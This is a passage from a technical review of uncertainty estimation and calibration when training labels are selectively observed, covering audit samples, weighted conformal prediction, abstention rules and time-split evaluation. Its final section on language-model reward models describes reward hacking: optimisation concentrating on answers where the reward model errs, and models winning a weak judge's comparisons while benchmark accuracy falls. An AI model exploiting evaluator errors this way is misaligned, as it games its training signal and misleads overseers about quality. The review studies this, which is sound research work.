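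They then trained classifiers to limit the worst-case error within such bounds. In their loan simulations, these classifiers were more accurate than those based on the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held. Chen and colleagues suggest that the formula's ratio is hard to estimate reliably. Liu and colleagues likewise derive ranges for an algorithm's achievable accuracy and fairness when decision-makers had information missing from the records.

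Bounds can be too wide to be useful when many outcomes are missing. For the South African women, McGovern and colleagues obtained a range of 12% to 68%. Bounds are most informative when at least one decision-maker labels nearly everyone, because few outcomes are then missing. An analyst can also use bounds to check a selection model. If the model's prediction falls outside them by more than sampling error, at least one of its assumptions is wrong.

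## Measuring and repairing calibration on the target population

Analysts usually check a model on held-out labelled cases. If an algorithm or an institution chose which cases to label, the held-out cases were selected the same way, and coverage on them can look adequate even when it is poor on the target population. Suppose nominal 90% intervals cover 95% of outcomes in a region that holds 90% of the labelled cases, and 60% in a second region that holds the rest. Coverage on the held-out cases is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%, slightly above the nominal level. If each region holds half of the target population, coverage on that population is only 77.5%.

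Reporting coverage by region would reveal this problem but not selection on unobservables. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.9, where one case in twenty had a label, intervals that fitted the labelled outcomes perfectly would cover about 90% of held-out labelled cases, but they covered only 17% of all outcomes.

### Drawing an audit sample

The most reliable check is to label a random sample of the target population, whatever rule chose the training cases:

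1. List the target population, or a large random sample of it, with the recorded inputs.
2. Divide it into regions before seeing any outcomes, for example by the estimated chance that a case has a label.
3. Draw cases at random within each region.
4. Obtain the outcome of every case drawn.
5. Report coverage and calibration error for each region. For overall coverage, average the regional figures, weighted by each region's share of the target population.

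With n cases and coverage c, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n). The table gives it in percentage points.

| Audit cases | Margin at 90% coverage | Margin at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 8.3 | ± 13.6 |
| 100 | ± 5.9 | ± 9.6 |
| 200 | ± 4.2 | ± 6.8 |
| 800 | ± 2.1 | ± 3.4 |

An audit of 200 cases can distinguish 77.5% coverage from 90%, but its estimate for a small region may be imprecise. If the selected-against region makes up a tenth of the target population, a simple random sample of 200 includes only about 20 cases from it. If coverage there is 60%, the margin of error is about 21 points. Drawing 100 cases from each region reduces that margin to about 10 points and barely changes the margin for overall coverage, which rises from 3.9 to 4.0 points.

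Calibration error is harder to measure with few cases because random variation inflates the estimate. In a bin of ten predictions made with 90% confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.07 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Small audits therefore need few bins. The analyst can also simulate outcomes from the model's predicted probabilities to see how large a gap would arise by chance.

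An audit can be expensive. A bank has to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse, and a hospital has to order tests that its doctors consider unnecessary. Missing outcomes also reintroduce the selection problem. If 30 of 200 audit cases never return an outcome and the intervals cover 153 of the other 170, coverage is 90% among the returned cases but could be anywhere from 76.5% to 91.5% in the full sample.

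### Choosing which test cases to label

An analyst who can label only a few test cases can choose them with an acquisition rule and correct for that choice with LURE, provided every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Coverage suits this method because it is an average. If the loss is 1 when an outcome falls outside its interval and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the share of outcomes outside their intervals.

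The possible saving in labels is modest in the two-region example. With half of the population in each region, 200 random labels give a margin of ± 5.8 points. The best division of 200 labels puts 62 in the region with 95% coverage and 138 in the region with 60% coverage. This reduces the margin to ± 4.9 points, which would take about 278 random labels. Finding the best division requires knowing the regional coverages in advance. Selecting by spread could be worse than random selection, because it rarely picks confident mistakes and gives very large weights to the few it does pick.

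Reweighting cannot help if no labels exist in part of the population, as with the patients whom doctors never screened. For this situation, Mittal and colleagues treat the choice of new test labels as a planning problem. The model under evaluation, Ψ, stays fixed. A second model, such as a Gaussian process or an ensemble, represents current beliefs about the true relation f. Each possible f implies a value for the average squared error of Ψ on the target population,

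g(f) = average of (y − Ψ(x))²,

so uncertainty about f becomes uncertainty about g(f). The planning works as follows:

1. Draw imagined outcomes for a candidate batch from the current beliefs.
2. Update the beliefs as if those outcomes were real.
3. Calculate the remaining variance of g(f).
4. Adjust the selection rule to favour batches that leave less variance.

The analyst then obtains real labels for the chosen batch, updates the beliefs and plans the next batch. This method gives priority to cases that are informative about a large unlabelled cluster. A lone outlier gets little priority if it hardly affects the average error, whereas ordinary active learning might select it because the ensemble members disagree on it.

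On real and simulated data with severe selection bias, Mittal and colleagues found that planning just one batch ahead worked better than the usual active-learning rules. Their smoothed version of the calculation needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer simulated runs than a standard method to estimate the direction of improvement equally well.

The method depends on the belief model. If an ensemble's members agree on the wrong outcomes in some region, the planner will treat the error of Ψ there as well known and request labels elsewhere. Mittal and colleagues report that keeping the beliefs accurate as more labels arrive is often difficult. Including random cases in each batch is still a useful safeguard.

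### Estimating errors in a new population from existing labels

Sometimes the target population has no labels, and the available labels come from a different population in which only selected cases were labelled. For example, a hospital may want to know how well another hospital's model will work on its own patients, when doctors at the other hospital tested only some of theirs. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose an estimator for this combination of covariate shift and selective labels.

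The analyst pools the inputs of the original (source) population and the target population, and estimates two quantities at each x. One is m(x), the model's expected loss on cases with inputs x, learned from the labelled source cases. The other is the weight

r(x) = P(target case | x) / P(labelled source case | x).

If the pooled data contain 30 target cases and 60 source cases at some x, and 12 of those source cases have labels, then r(x) = 30/12 = 2.5. Each labelled case stands for 2.5 target cases. With n target cases, the estimated loss on the target population is

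(1/n) [Σ m(x) + Σ r(x)(ℓ − m(x))].

The first sum adds up the losses that m predicts for the target cases. The second uses the labelled source cases, where the actual loss ℓ is known, to correct for errors in those predictions. To avoid overfitting, the analyst estimates m and r on different data from those used in the sums.

The correction makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in m and r, because the remaining bias depends on the product of those errors. If both are off by about 10%, the bias is on the order of 1%, whereas an estimate based on m alone or on weights alone would have a bias on the order of 10%. The loss can be any fixed function, so using a loss of 1 for each missed outcome would turn this into an estimate of coverage, although Ulichney and Coston tested it only on average absolute error.

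The method relies on four assumptions:

- Among source cases with the same recorded inputs, having a label is unrelated to the outcome.
- The relation of outcome to input is the same in both populations.
- Every kind of source case has a chance of being labelled above some fixed minimum.
- There is a limit on how much more common any kind of case can be in the target population than in the source.

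Recorded data cannot test the first two, and the third is only partly testable.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on intensive-care records from several American hospitals. They trained a model on one hospital with a fairly typical mix of patients and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. They used the patients' real characteristics but simulated the outcomes and the selection of labels so that they would know the true errors.

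Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals that had not supplied the training data. A method that corrected only for covariate shift became more biased as labelling depended more strongly on patients' characteristics. A method that corrected only for selective labels was approximately unbiased at the hospital that supplied the training data, but biased at the other three. Their estimator's advantage was smaller in total error than in bias. At two of the three hospitals, one of the simpler methods had about the same total error, and at the third the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

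A further evaluation used real laboratory results, which existed only if a clinician had ordered the test in the first 12 or 24 hours. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, the uncorrected error estimates for two hospitals were much lower than the corrected ones. The true errors are unknown, and the assumption about labelling is doubtful because clinicians may order a BNP test for symptoms they see at the bedside, whereas the recorded inputs were demographics, admission details and the type of unit.

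In simulations, Ulichney and Coston also violated the assumptions one at a time. When an unrecorded factor affected both labelling and outcomes, every estimator, including theirs, became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The same happened when the relationship between input and outcome differed between the populations. Their estimator was fairly robust to thin overlap and stayed unbiased when one tail of the source population had no labels. In that tail the estimate relies on extrapolating m(x), so this result may not hold where errors follow a different pattern.

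### Rescaling the stated confidence

Once an audit has found a problem, the simplest repair for a classifier is temperature scaling. A network produces a raw score for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before the softmax is applied, which changes the probabilities but not the predicted class. The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled cases kept out of training. If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the network's confidence in the first is 98%. With T = 2, the scores become 2 and 0 and the confidence falls to 88%.

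For numerical outcomes, the equivalent is to multiply the width of every interval by one factor. In the two-region example, coverage on the held-out labels is 91.5%, so an analyst who chose the factor using those labels would narrow every interval by about 5% to reach 90%, assuming normal errors. Coverage on the target population would then fall from 77.5% to 75.5%, further below 90%.

Choosing the factor on an audit sample would instead widen the intervals by about 53% and bring overall coverage to 90%. But coverage would be 99.7% in one region and 80% in the other, because a single factor cannot correct two regions with different errors.

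Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested temperature scaling on satellite and aerial images. They extracted features with 16 fixed networks, most of them pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs, and fitted a linear classifier to the features for each of four data sets. They chose the temperature T on 400 clean images and then added simulated cloud to the test images. By the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy had fallen from 84% to 34%.

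| Networks trained on | Calibration error, clean images | Under cloud, before scaling | Under cloud, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Temperature scaling left the calibration error under cloud almost unchanged. Averaging five linear classifiers with different random starts helped somewhat at this level, but a large error remained. For one of the satellite networks, the ensemble reduced the calibration error by 0.026 at the third level and increased it by 0.027 at the fifth. All five classifiers used the same fixed features, so these results are weaker evidence about deep ensembles than results from five separately trained networks would be.

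Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but tripled the calibration error on clean images to 0.108. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot simply fix calibration under shift after training. Cloud hides part of the image, which selective labelling does not, but in both cases T depends only on the errors in the data used to choose it. Calibration transferred just as unevenly in the materials experiments with fluorine compounds.

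### A prior that depends on the new input

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, instead try to increase uncertainty specifically for inputs unlike the training data. They name selection bias as one cause of such differences.

In an ordinary Bayesian neural network, beliefs about the network's weights do not depend on which new input x* the user asks about. Slavutsky and Blei use a prior that depends on both the training inputs and x*. For a yes-or-no outcome, suppose some setting of the network weights predicts a probability p(x) for each input. The prior for that setting is proportional to the product of

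p(x) × (1 − p(x))

over all the training inputs and x*. Each factor is largest, at 0.25, when p(x) is 0.5 and falls to about 0.02 when p(x) is 0.98. Including x* therefore favours settings that leave its outcome uncertain. If x* is close to the training data, the labels there largely determine the prediction and the extra factor has little effect. If x* is far away, many settings fit the labels about equally well, and the extra factor favours the less confident ones.

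Calculating the posterior exactly for every x* would take too long, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network that takes a summary of the training inputs together with x* and returns an approximate posterior for the last layer of the main network. To give the second network examples of shifted populations, they draw many small random samples from the training data, some of which have an unusual mix of cases by chance. A penalty on differences in loss between samples discourages solutions that work only for a typical mix.

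Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the target population if the training data include every kind of case in that population. But the number required can be very large. If a region holds 10% of the labels and half of the target population, a random sample of 20 cases will draw at least half its cases from that region only about once in 140,000 tries. The simulations used 30 samples at each of 30 training steps.

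Slavutsky and Blei compared the method with three others designed to give less certain predictions far from the training data, but not with deep ensembles or MC dropout. In one simulation, the training data had no inputs in the middle of the range. The new method had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 for the best competitor, and the same accuracy of 90%. Its uncertainty was also higher in the gap than at the edges, which dropout in a network with one hidden layer cannot achieve.

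On real image and tabular data, the method had the highest accuracy in all six classification tests and the lowest or nearly the lowest error in three regression tests. These tests did not measure calibration, so the evidence for better uncertainty estimates comes from simulations with 500 training cases and eight hidden units. The features below the last layer stay fixed, so the method cannot recover information that the main network discarded. Its prior contains no information about outcomes that are missing because of an unrecorded factor. An analyst could try the method where inputs have shifted, but would still need an audit to know whether its intervals had the right width.

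### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of prediction intervals from a model's observed errors, and its coverage guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. In the simplest version, the analyst divides the labelled cases into a training set and a calibration set, trains the model on the first, and measures its absolute errors on the second. The analyst then sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% intervals, the half-width is the error whose position in that list is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up to a whole number, where n is the number of calibration cases. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and new cases to come from the same population.

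*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to calibration cases from a population other than the target. Each calibration case gets a weight w(x), which is how common its inputs x are in the target population divided by how common they are among the labelled cases. If the labelled cases were selected from the target population, w(x) is proportional to one over the chance that a case with inputs x was labelled. The weights need only be correct up to a constant factor, which cancels in the calculation.

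The procedure for a new case x* is:

1. Calculate the absolute error |y − μ(x)| for every calibration case, where μ(x) is the ensemble's average prediction.
2. Add up the weights of all the calibration cases and of x*, and call the total W.
3. Sort the calibration errors from smallest to largest and add up their weights in that order.
4. Stop when the running total reaches 0.9 × W. The error at that point is the weighted quantile, q.
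5. Report the interval μ(x*) ± q.

The new case's error is unknown, so the calculation treats it as infinite. The interval is therefore infinite if the calibration cases together account for less than 90% of W.

Suppose the two-region example has 100 calibration cases. The well-sampled region holds 90% of the labels and half of the target population, so each of its cases has a weight of 0.5/0.9. The selected-against region holds 10% of the labels and the other half of the population, so each of its cases has a weight of 0.5/0.1. The second weight is nine times the first, so we can use weights of 1 and 9. The table counts the cases with errors up to each size.

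| Error at most | Well-sampled cases | Selected-against cases | All cases | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 2 | 62 | 78 |
| 1.0 | 86 | 5 | 91 | 131 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 7 | 97 | 153 |
| 2.0 | 90 | 9 | 99 | 171 |
| 2.5 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 180 |

Ordinary conformal prediction needs 0.9 × 101 = 90.9 cases, so it returns ± 1.0. Judging by these cases, that interval would cover 96% of outcomes in the well-sampled region and 50% in the other, or about 73% of the target population. With weights, a new case from the selected-against region brings W to 189, so the running total must reach 170.1, which gives ± 2.0. A new case from the well-sampled region brings W to 181 and also gets ± 2.0. A case from a rarer region with a weight of 25 would get an infinite interval, because the calibration cases would hold only 180/205, or 88%, of the total weight, which is less than the required 90%.

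These intervals have the same width in both regions, although the errors differ greatly. To use the ensemble's information about which cases are harder, the analyst can divide each error by the ensemble's predicted standard deviation at x before sorting. The interval for x* is then μ(x*) plus or minus q times the predicted standard deviation at x*. The guarantee holds for any such score, but a good score makes the intervals narrower.

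A new outcome from the target population is guaranteed at least a 90% probability of falling inside its interval, for any model and any number of calibration cases. The guarantee requires correct weights, the same relationship between input and outcome in both populations, and a nonzero chance of drawing labelled cases from each part of the target population.

Tibshirani and colleagues checked this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using linear regression and 5,000 random divisions of the data. Shifting the test inputs reduced the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals from 90.2% to 82.2%. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but it varied more from one division to the next because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the quantile. In the two-region example, the effective sample size of the 100 calibration cases is 180²/(90 × 1 +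 10 × 81) = 36.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026) states in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that even without a shift, about half of large calibration sets produce intervals that cover less than the stated level. The remedy is to aim for a higher level. If no weight exceeds four times the average, an analyst who wants to be 95% sure of at least 95% coverage needs 9,600 calibration cases to get finite intervals under a simple bound, and 1,100 under a sharper one.

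The guarantee also holds only on average across regions. Pournaderi gives the example of a group that makes up 0.05% of the labelled data and 1% of the target population, with a weight of about 21. This reduces precision less than one might expect from that weight, because the loss depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of target cases with the largest weights, which is 5.2. But all the outcomes in a group this small could fall outside their 95% intervals while overall coverage stayed at 95% or above. For a guarantee within a region, the analyst has to calibrate on cases from that region alone. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine such cases, and a stable one requires many more.

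### When earlier data influence later inputs

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the target population does not depend on the labelled data. This assumption fails in protein design, where an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then searches for a new protein with a high predicted value. The search favours proteins whose value the model overestimates, so errors on designed proteins can be larger than errors on the calibration data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, extended the method's guarantee to this situation.

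Their method tests possible outcomes y for the new protein one at a time, each time adding the protein to the data as if y were its measured value. The weight of each existing protein depends on how likely the search would be to propose it after training on all the other proteins, including the new one with outcome y. The interval contains every y for which the new protein's error is no larger than the weighted quantile.

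The analyst therefore needs to know the probabilities with which the search proposes proteins and how the original ones were chosen. The general method also requires retraining the model for each existing protein and each possible outcome. With 100 proteins and 50 possible outcomes, that is about 5,000 models, or 25,000 networks for an ensemble of five. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that ensembles alone have no formal guarantee, and that conformal prediction can calibrate their uncertainty estimates. The coverage again holds on average, not separately for each designed protein.

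Active learning repeats this dependence in every round. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) address it in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. They weight each case, calibration or new, by the probability that it arrived last, given the full set of cases but not their order.

Suppose there is only one earlier case, A, and the new case is B. Both were equally likely to be the starting case. The acquisition rule selects B with probability 0.3 after starting with A, and would have selected A with probability 0.1 after starting with B. The order A then B is therefore three times as likely as B then A, so B gets a weight of 0.75 and A gets 0.25. The outcome probabilities cancel because outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in every round.

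In general, the calculation covers every possible order of the cases, and ten earlier cases plus one new case have 39,916,800 orders. Prinster and colleagues derive practical versions for active learning and design, in which much of the calculation cancels. In simulated protein-design and active-learning tasks, these versions maintained their coverage when existing methods did not.

The versions for active learning need the acquisition rule's selection probabilities, including those it would have used if it had seen the cases in a different order. This is another reason to save the rule and its random element along with the labels. If the rule always takes the top-scoring case, most orders are impossible, so few calibration cases may have any weight and the intervals can become infinite.

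### Errors that weighting cannot repair

When an institution selected the cases, the analyst usually has to estimate the weights, for example with a classifier that distinguishes labelled cases from target cases. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that errors in the weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by at most half the average absolute error, when the true weights average 1. If the estimated weights are wrong by 0.2 on average, nominal 90% intervals could cover as little as 80% of outcomes.

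A region without labels is a more serious problem. If a clinic tests nobody under 30, the correct weight for a 25-year-old is infinite and no finite interval has guaranteed coverage. A smooth classifier may still return a finite weight, and the procedure will then give an ordinary-looking interval based entirely on older patients' errors. The analyst should look for unlabelled regions before calculating any weights.

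If selection depends on unobserved factors that also affect the outcome, the method fails even when the exact probability of a label is known at every x, just as weighting could not correct the repayment rate in the loan example. Conformal prediction widens or narrows the intervals until they contain 90% of the labelled outcomes, but unrecorded outcomes may fall outside them more often. Temperature scaling on selected labels has the same flaw.

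An audit sample avoids all three problems if every sampled case has an observed outcome, because ordinary conformal prediction on a random sample of the target population needs no weights. With 200 audit cases, the analyst can use 100 at random to set the interval width and the other 100 to check coverage. The half-width is the 91st smallest of the first 100 errors. On average, the intervals cover about 90% of the target population, though the coverage of any one set of intervals typically differs from 90% by about three points. The analyst can estimate that set's coverage from the other 100 cases only to within about six points, and its regional coverage less precisely.

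## Deciding where the deployed model may be relied on

For each new case, the user of a deployed model can accept the prediction, abstain and pass the case to a person, or collect more labels before relying on the model. The usual abstention rule gives each case an uncertainty score s(x) and accepts the prediction if

s(x) ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold. Researchers often call the accepted share of cases "coverage". It is unrelated to the coverage of prediction intervals, so "acceptance rate" is a clearer name.

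The best threshold for abstaining depends on the losses assigned to errors and reviews. If an error's loss is 10 times a review's, abstaining has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. The uncertainty score therefore has to reflect the true chance of an error in the target population, and actively selecting the training data can prevent the spread of ensemble or dropout predictions from doing so.

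### A worked example of abstention

Suppose a model has to classify 1,000 cases and its user abstains wherever the spread is high.

| Group | Cases | Error rate | Spread | Decision | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well sampled | 800 | 5% | Low | Accept | 40 |
| Sparsely sampled | 150 | 25% | High | Abstain | 0 |
| Selection biased every ensemble member | 50 | 40% | Low | Accept | 20 |

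The 850 accepted cases contain 60 errors, a rate of about 7.1%. The user expected 5%, the error rate in the well-sampled group. The 50 biased cases make up 6% of the accepted cases but account for a third of the errors.

The spread is still useful here. Without abstention, the model would make about 98 errors in the 1,000 cases. With the costs above, reviewing the sparse group costs 150 and prevents errors that would cost 375. Reviewing the biased group would cost 50 and prevent errors that would cost 200, but the user could not learn from the spread that this group needs review.

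A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose the user also rejects the half of the well-sampled group with the higher spread, and that half contains 30 of the group's 40 errors. The accepted cases then include 30 errors in 450, or 6.7%. The user reviews 400 more cases but reduces the error rate by less than half a percentage point. The remaining well-sampled cases have an error rate of 2.5%, so the gap between the expected and actual rates has grown.

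An audit of the accepted cases would reveal the excess errors, but a simple random sample needs about 600 labels to distinguish a 7.1% error rate from 5%. The audit needs far fewer labels if records of how the training labels were selected identify the biased region. Thirty labels from that region would reveal about 12 errors, compared with one or two at a 5% error rate. The user can then abstain throughout the region, regardless of the spread.

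Labels from the target population can also improve the abstention rule itself. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) applied a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. The method uses an ensemble of snapshots saved during training and selects the cases where the ensemble is most uncertain for labeling. It then trains the ensemble further on those labels and on some of the ensemble's own averaged predictions. With 100 labels, accuracy averaged over all acceptance rates was 88.8%, compared with 79.4% for earlier methods. But like other rules based on the model's own uncertainty, it would probably miss the 50 biased cases in the example above.

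### Four tasks and the scores they need

A good score for abstention may be a poor one for other purposes. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compares the ideal scores for four tasks used to evaluate uncertainty methods. In the table, A is the expected loss of the best possible predictor at x, and E is the actual model's extra loss, or reducible error.

| Task | Purpose | Ideal score |
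|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Reject predictions that are likely to be wrong | A + E |
| Identifying reducible error | Reject predictions that a better model would improve | E |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Find inputs that come from a different source | Density of x in the other source, divided by its density in the training source |
| Active learning | Choose the label that improves the model most | Expected fall in average loss after retraining with that label |

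The active-learning score in the table is for choosing one label at a time. If the goal is instead to learn as much as possible about the network's weights, the ideal score for one label is mutual information. A user who wants to limit both total and reducible error needs the score (1 − λ)A + λE, with λ between ½ and 1.

Four hypothetical hospital scans show how far these scores can diverge.

| Scan | A | E | Density ratio | Fall in average loss from one label |
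|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan of a common type | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Very rare condition | 0.02 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.0003 |
| Scan from a new machine, read correctly | 0.02 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.0001 |
| One of a large group that the model often misreads | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.0050 |

Selective prediction rejects the blurred scan first because its total expected loss is the highest, at 0.31. The scan showing the rare condition has the largest reducible error, and the scan from the new machine is the most unusual input. The best scan to label is the one from the large group, because its label would also correct the model's predictions on many similar scans.

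Paplhám and colleagues then tested fourteen methods, including deep ensembles and MC dropout. They estimated the true probability of each class from images that several people had labelled. The main set, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 photographs. The table gives rank correlations between the methods' rankings on different tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The middle column is a median over five image sets from fields such as microscopy and tree identification, leaving out three with unstable rankings.

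| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | Specialist images | Ages of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible error, repeated with new random seeds | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Reducible error and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Reducible error and out-of-distribution detection | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Reducible error and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

The ranking by reducible error was stable between seeds, so noise alone does not explain the low correlations. Selective prediction gave nearly the same ranking only because, on most of these data sets, the cases with the largest total error also had the largest reducible error. On one set of tree images where this was less true, the correlation fell to 0.25.

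Even the exact reducible error was often a poor guide to which images to label. On the specialist images it did no better than random choice, and its median result was 4% worse for networks trained on one label per image. It beat random choice by 2.8% to 7.5% on the face images, but standard scores such as entropy generally did better on both sets of images. These results limit Khorasani and colleagues' earlier finding that selecting by exact reducible error worked well on artificial images. A large error at one input is a good reason to request a label only if the label also improves predictions elsewhere.

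These results explain why a method's success at one task does not show that it will work for another. Out-of-distribution detection is a particularly weak basis for trusting a model trained on selected labels, because the ideal detection score does not depend on outcomes. In the loan example, the refused applicants have the same recorded files as the accepted ones, so even a perfect detector would not flag them. Paplhám and colleagues had labels for every test image, so their benchmarks do not test this kind of selection. An analyst who wants to use the spread of predictions to decide when the model should abstain should measure errors on cases from the target population where the model does not abstain.

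### Rehearsing deployment on later data

A user can rehearse deployment by training on earlier data and testing on later data:

1. Sort the labelled cases by the date of measurement and divide them into periods.
2. Train the model on the earliest periods.
3. Set the abstention threshold and any recalibration on the next period.
4. Measure the errors among accepted and rejected cases in the period after that.
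5. Move forward one period and repeat.

Two related studies from 2025 did much of this with a pharmaceutical company's internal data, although they measured calibration over all test compounds rather than errors after abstention. Chemists had chosen which compounds to measure, often working through one family of related molecules after another. Both studies divided the data from each assay (a laboratory test of one property) into five consecutive periods. They trained models on the first one, two or three periods, validated them on the next, and tested them on the one after that.

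Svensson, Friesacher and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Under Distribution Shift*, predicted numerical measurements in ten assays. They compared a deep ensemble of 50 networks, 500 dropout passes and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The ensemble and dropout usually performed about equally well, and no method was consistently best. Predictions were worse for assays tied to a single drug project, where the distribution of outcomes changed most. But after recalibration on the validation period, most stated confidence levels were fairly close to the observed ones.

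For one difficult assay, the meaning of the random forest's uncertainty changed as training data accumulated. With one period of training data, uncertainty was high for most test compounds. With two, it seemed unrelated to how close a compound was to the training data. Only with three were the most uncertain groups of compounds also the furthest from the training data. Svensson and colleagues suggest collecting more data overall when uncertainty is high everywhere and errors are large, and collecting data in specific regions when only those regions have high uncertainty.

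*Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) used an ensemble of 25 networks and 400 dropout passes to predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a compound was active enough, in 15 assays. The table shows how often each method had the lowest calibration error or was statistically tied for the lowest.

| Method | Project-specific assays, 21 tests | General assays, 24 tests |
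|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 13 | 13 |
| Single network | 11 | 5 |
| MC dropout | Much less often | 7 |

The ensemble clearly outperformed a single network on the general assays, which measure properties such as solubility and toxicity and whose data changed less over time. This advantage nearly disappeared on the project-specific assays, where a warning about unfamiliar compounds would be most useful. Friesacher and colleagues suspect that changes in the share of active compounds caused this, though they did not test it separately.

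A method's results in one period rarely predicted its results in another. Recalibrating the ensemble on the validation period improved calibration in 8 of the 15 assays but helped less as the test compounds became less similar to the validation compounds. Friesacher and colleagues therefore recommend re-evaluating the methods whenever new data arrive.

A rehearsal of this kind tests the model only on compounds that chemists later chose to measure. Those are the right compounds if the model will help with the next round of similar choices, but not if it will screen millions of compounds that no chemist has considered. Selection can also enter through the choice of test results. In most of the assays studied by Svensson and colleagues, 30% to 60% of the results were only upper limits, because the compound's effect was too weak to measure exactly. They tested the models only on exact measurements,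 so the models' good calibration may not extend to weak compounds. An analyst can partly check this by comparing predictions for those compounds with the recorded limits.

### Reward models and outputs optimised against them

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the language model or to pick the best of several answers. Selection therefore happens twice, first when someone chooses which pairs people compare and later when optimisation favours answers with high scores. As with the protein designs discussed earlier, the reward model's errors influence which answers it is used to score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons and still fail, because optimisation may concentrate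 on answers where its error is large.

#### Choosing which answers to label

Early results for ensembles were discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used the spread of an ensemble's predictions to choose 4,096 comparisons between summaries and found no improvement over random choice. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, but the rank correlation between its spread and its error was only 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained language model.

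Active selection worked better when it used information from outside the reward model. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to judge each step of a maths solution. They mostly selected solutions that an earlier reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. Using a larger reward model in place of human labellers, they estimated that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as uniform selection. Checking final answers against the answer key revealed confident mistakes, which a rule based on the spread tends to miss. Retraining the selecting model during data collection was unstable and gave no further improvement.

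More recent work again found little benefit from selecting data by the model's own uncertainty. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters directly on comparisons collected during training. Their active rule chose prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large gap in implied reward. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random and took about 20 times as long per round.

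Oh and colleagues also found that scores from a weak judge could be misleading. Some models beat their starting versions in more than 90% of that judge's comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. The active rule prevented such collapses in one small model, but it did not use an ensemble, so the study is only indirect evidence about choosing comparisons by an ensemble's spread.

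#### What the members share

Many recent reward-model ensembles share most of their weights to save computation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, adds several small networks to one frozen language model and uses the standard deviation of their outputs to set upper and lower bounds on each reward. The shared features limit how much the members can differ, as they do for the linear classifiers trained to disagree.

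*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several designs and finds that the size and initial weights of the underlying model matter most. One of its measures, useful for judging an abstention rule, is the share of comparisons in which the two answers' reward intervals do not overlap but people preferred the answer with the lower reward. These are confident mistakes, like the 20 errors in the biased group of the abstention example.

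Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement cannot reveal such mistakes. Suppose each of J members makes an error c + u, where c is the same for all members and u is independent for each. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) Var(u).

In an ensemble of five, if the error shared by all members has variance Var(c) = 0.9 and each member's own error has variance Var(u) = 0.1, the expected disagreement is 0.08 and the ensemble's error variance is 0.92. In a second ensemble of five with these two values reversed, the expected disagreement is 0.72 and the error variance is 0.28. The ensemble whose members agree more therefore has over three times the error variance of the other.

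No analysis of the scores alone can recover c. Five members could each give an answer 7 out of 10 whether it deserves 7 or 4. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

Searching for high scores makes the shared error more harmful. If a developer generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most

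√(2v log K),

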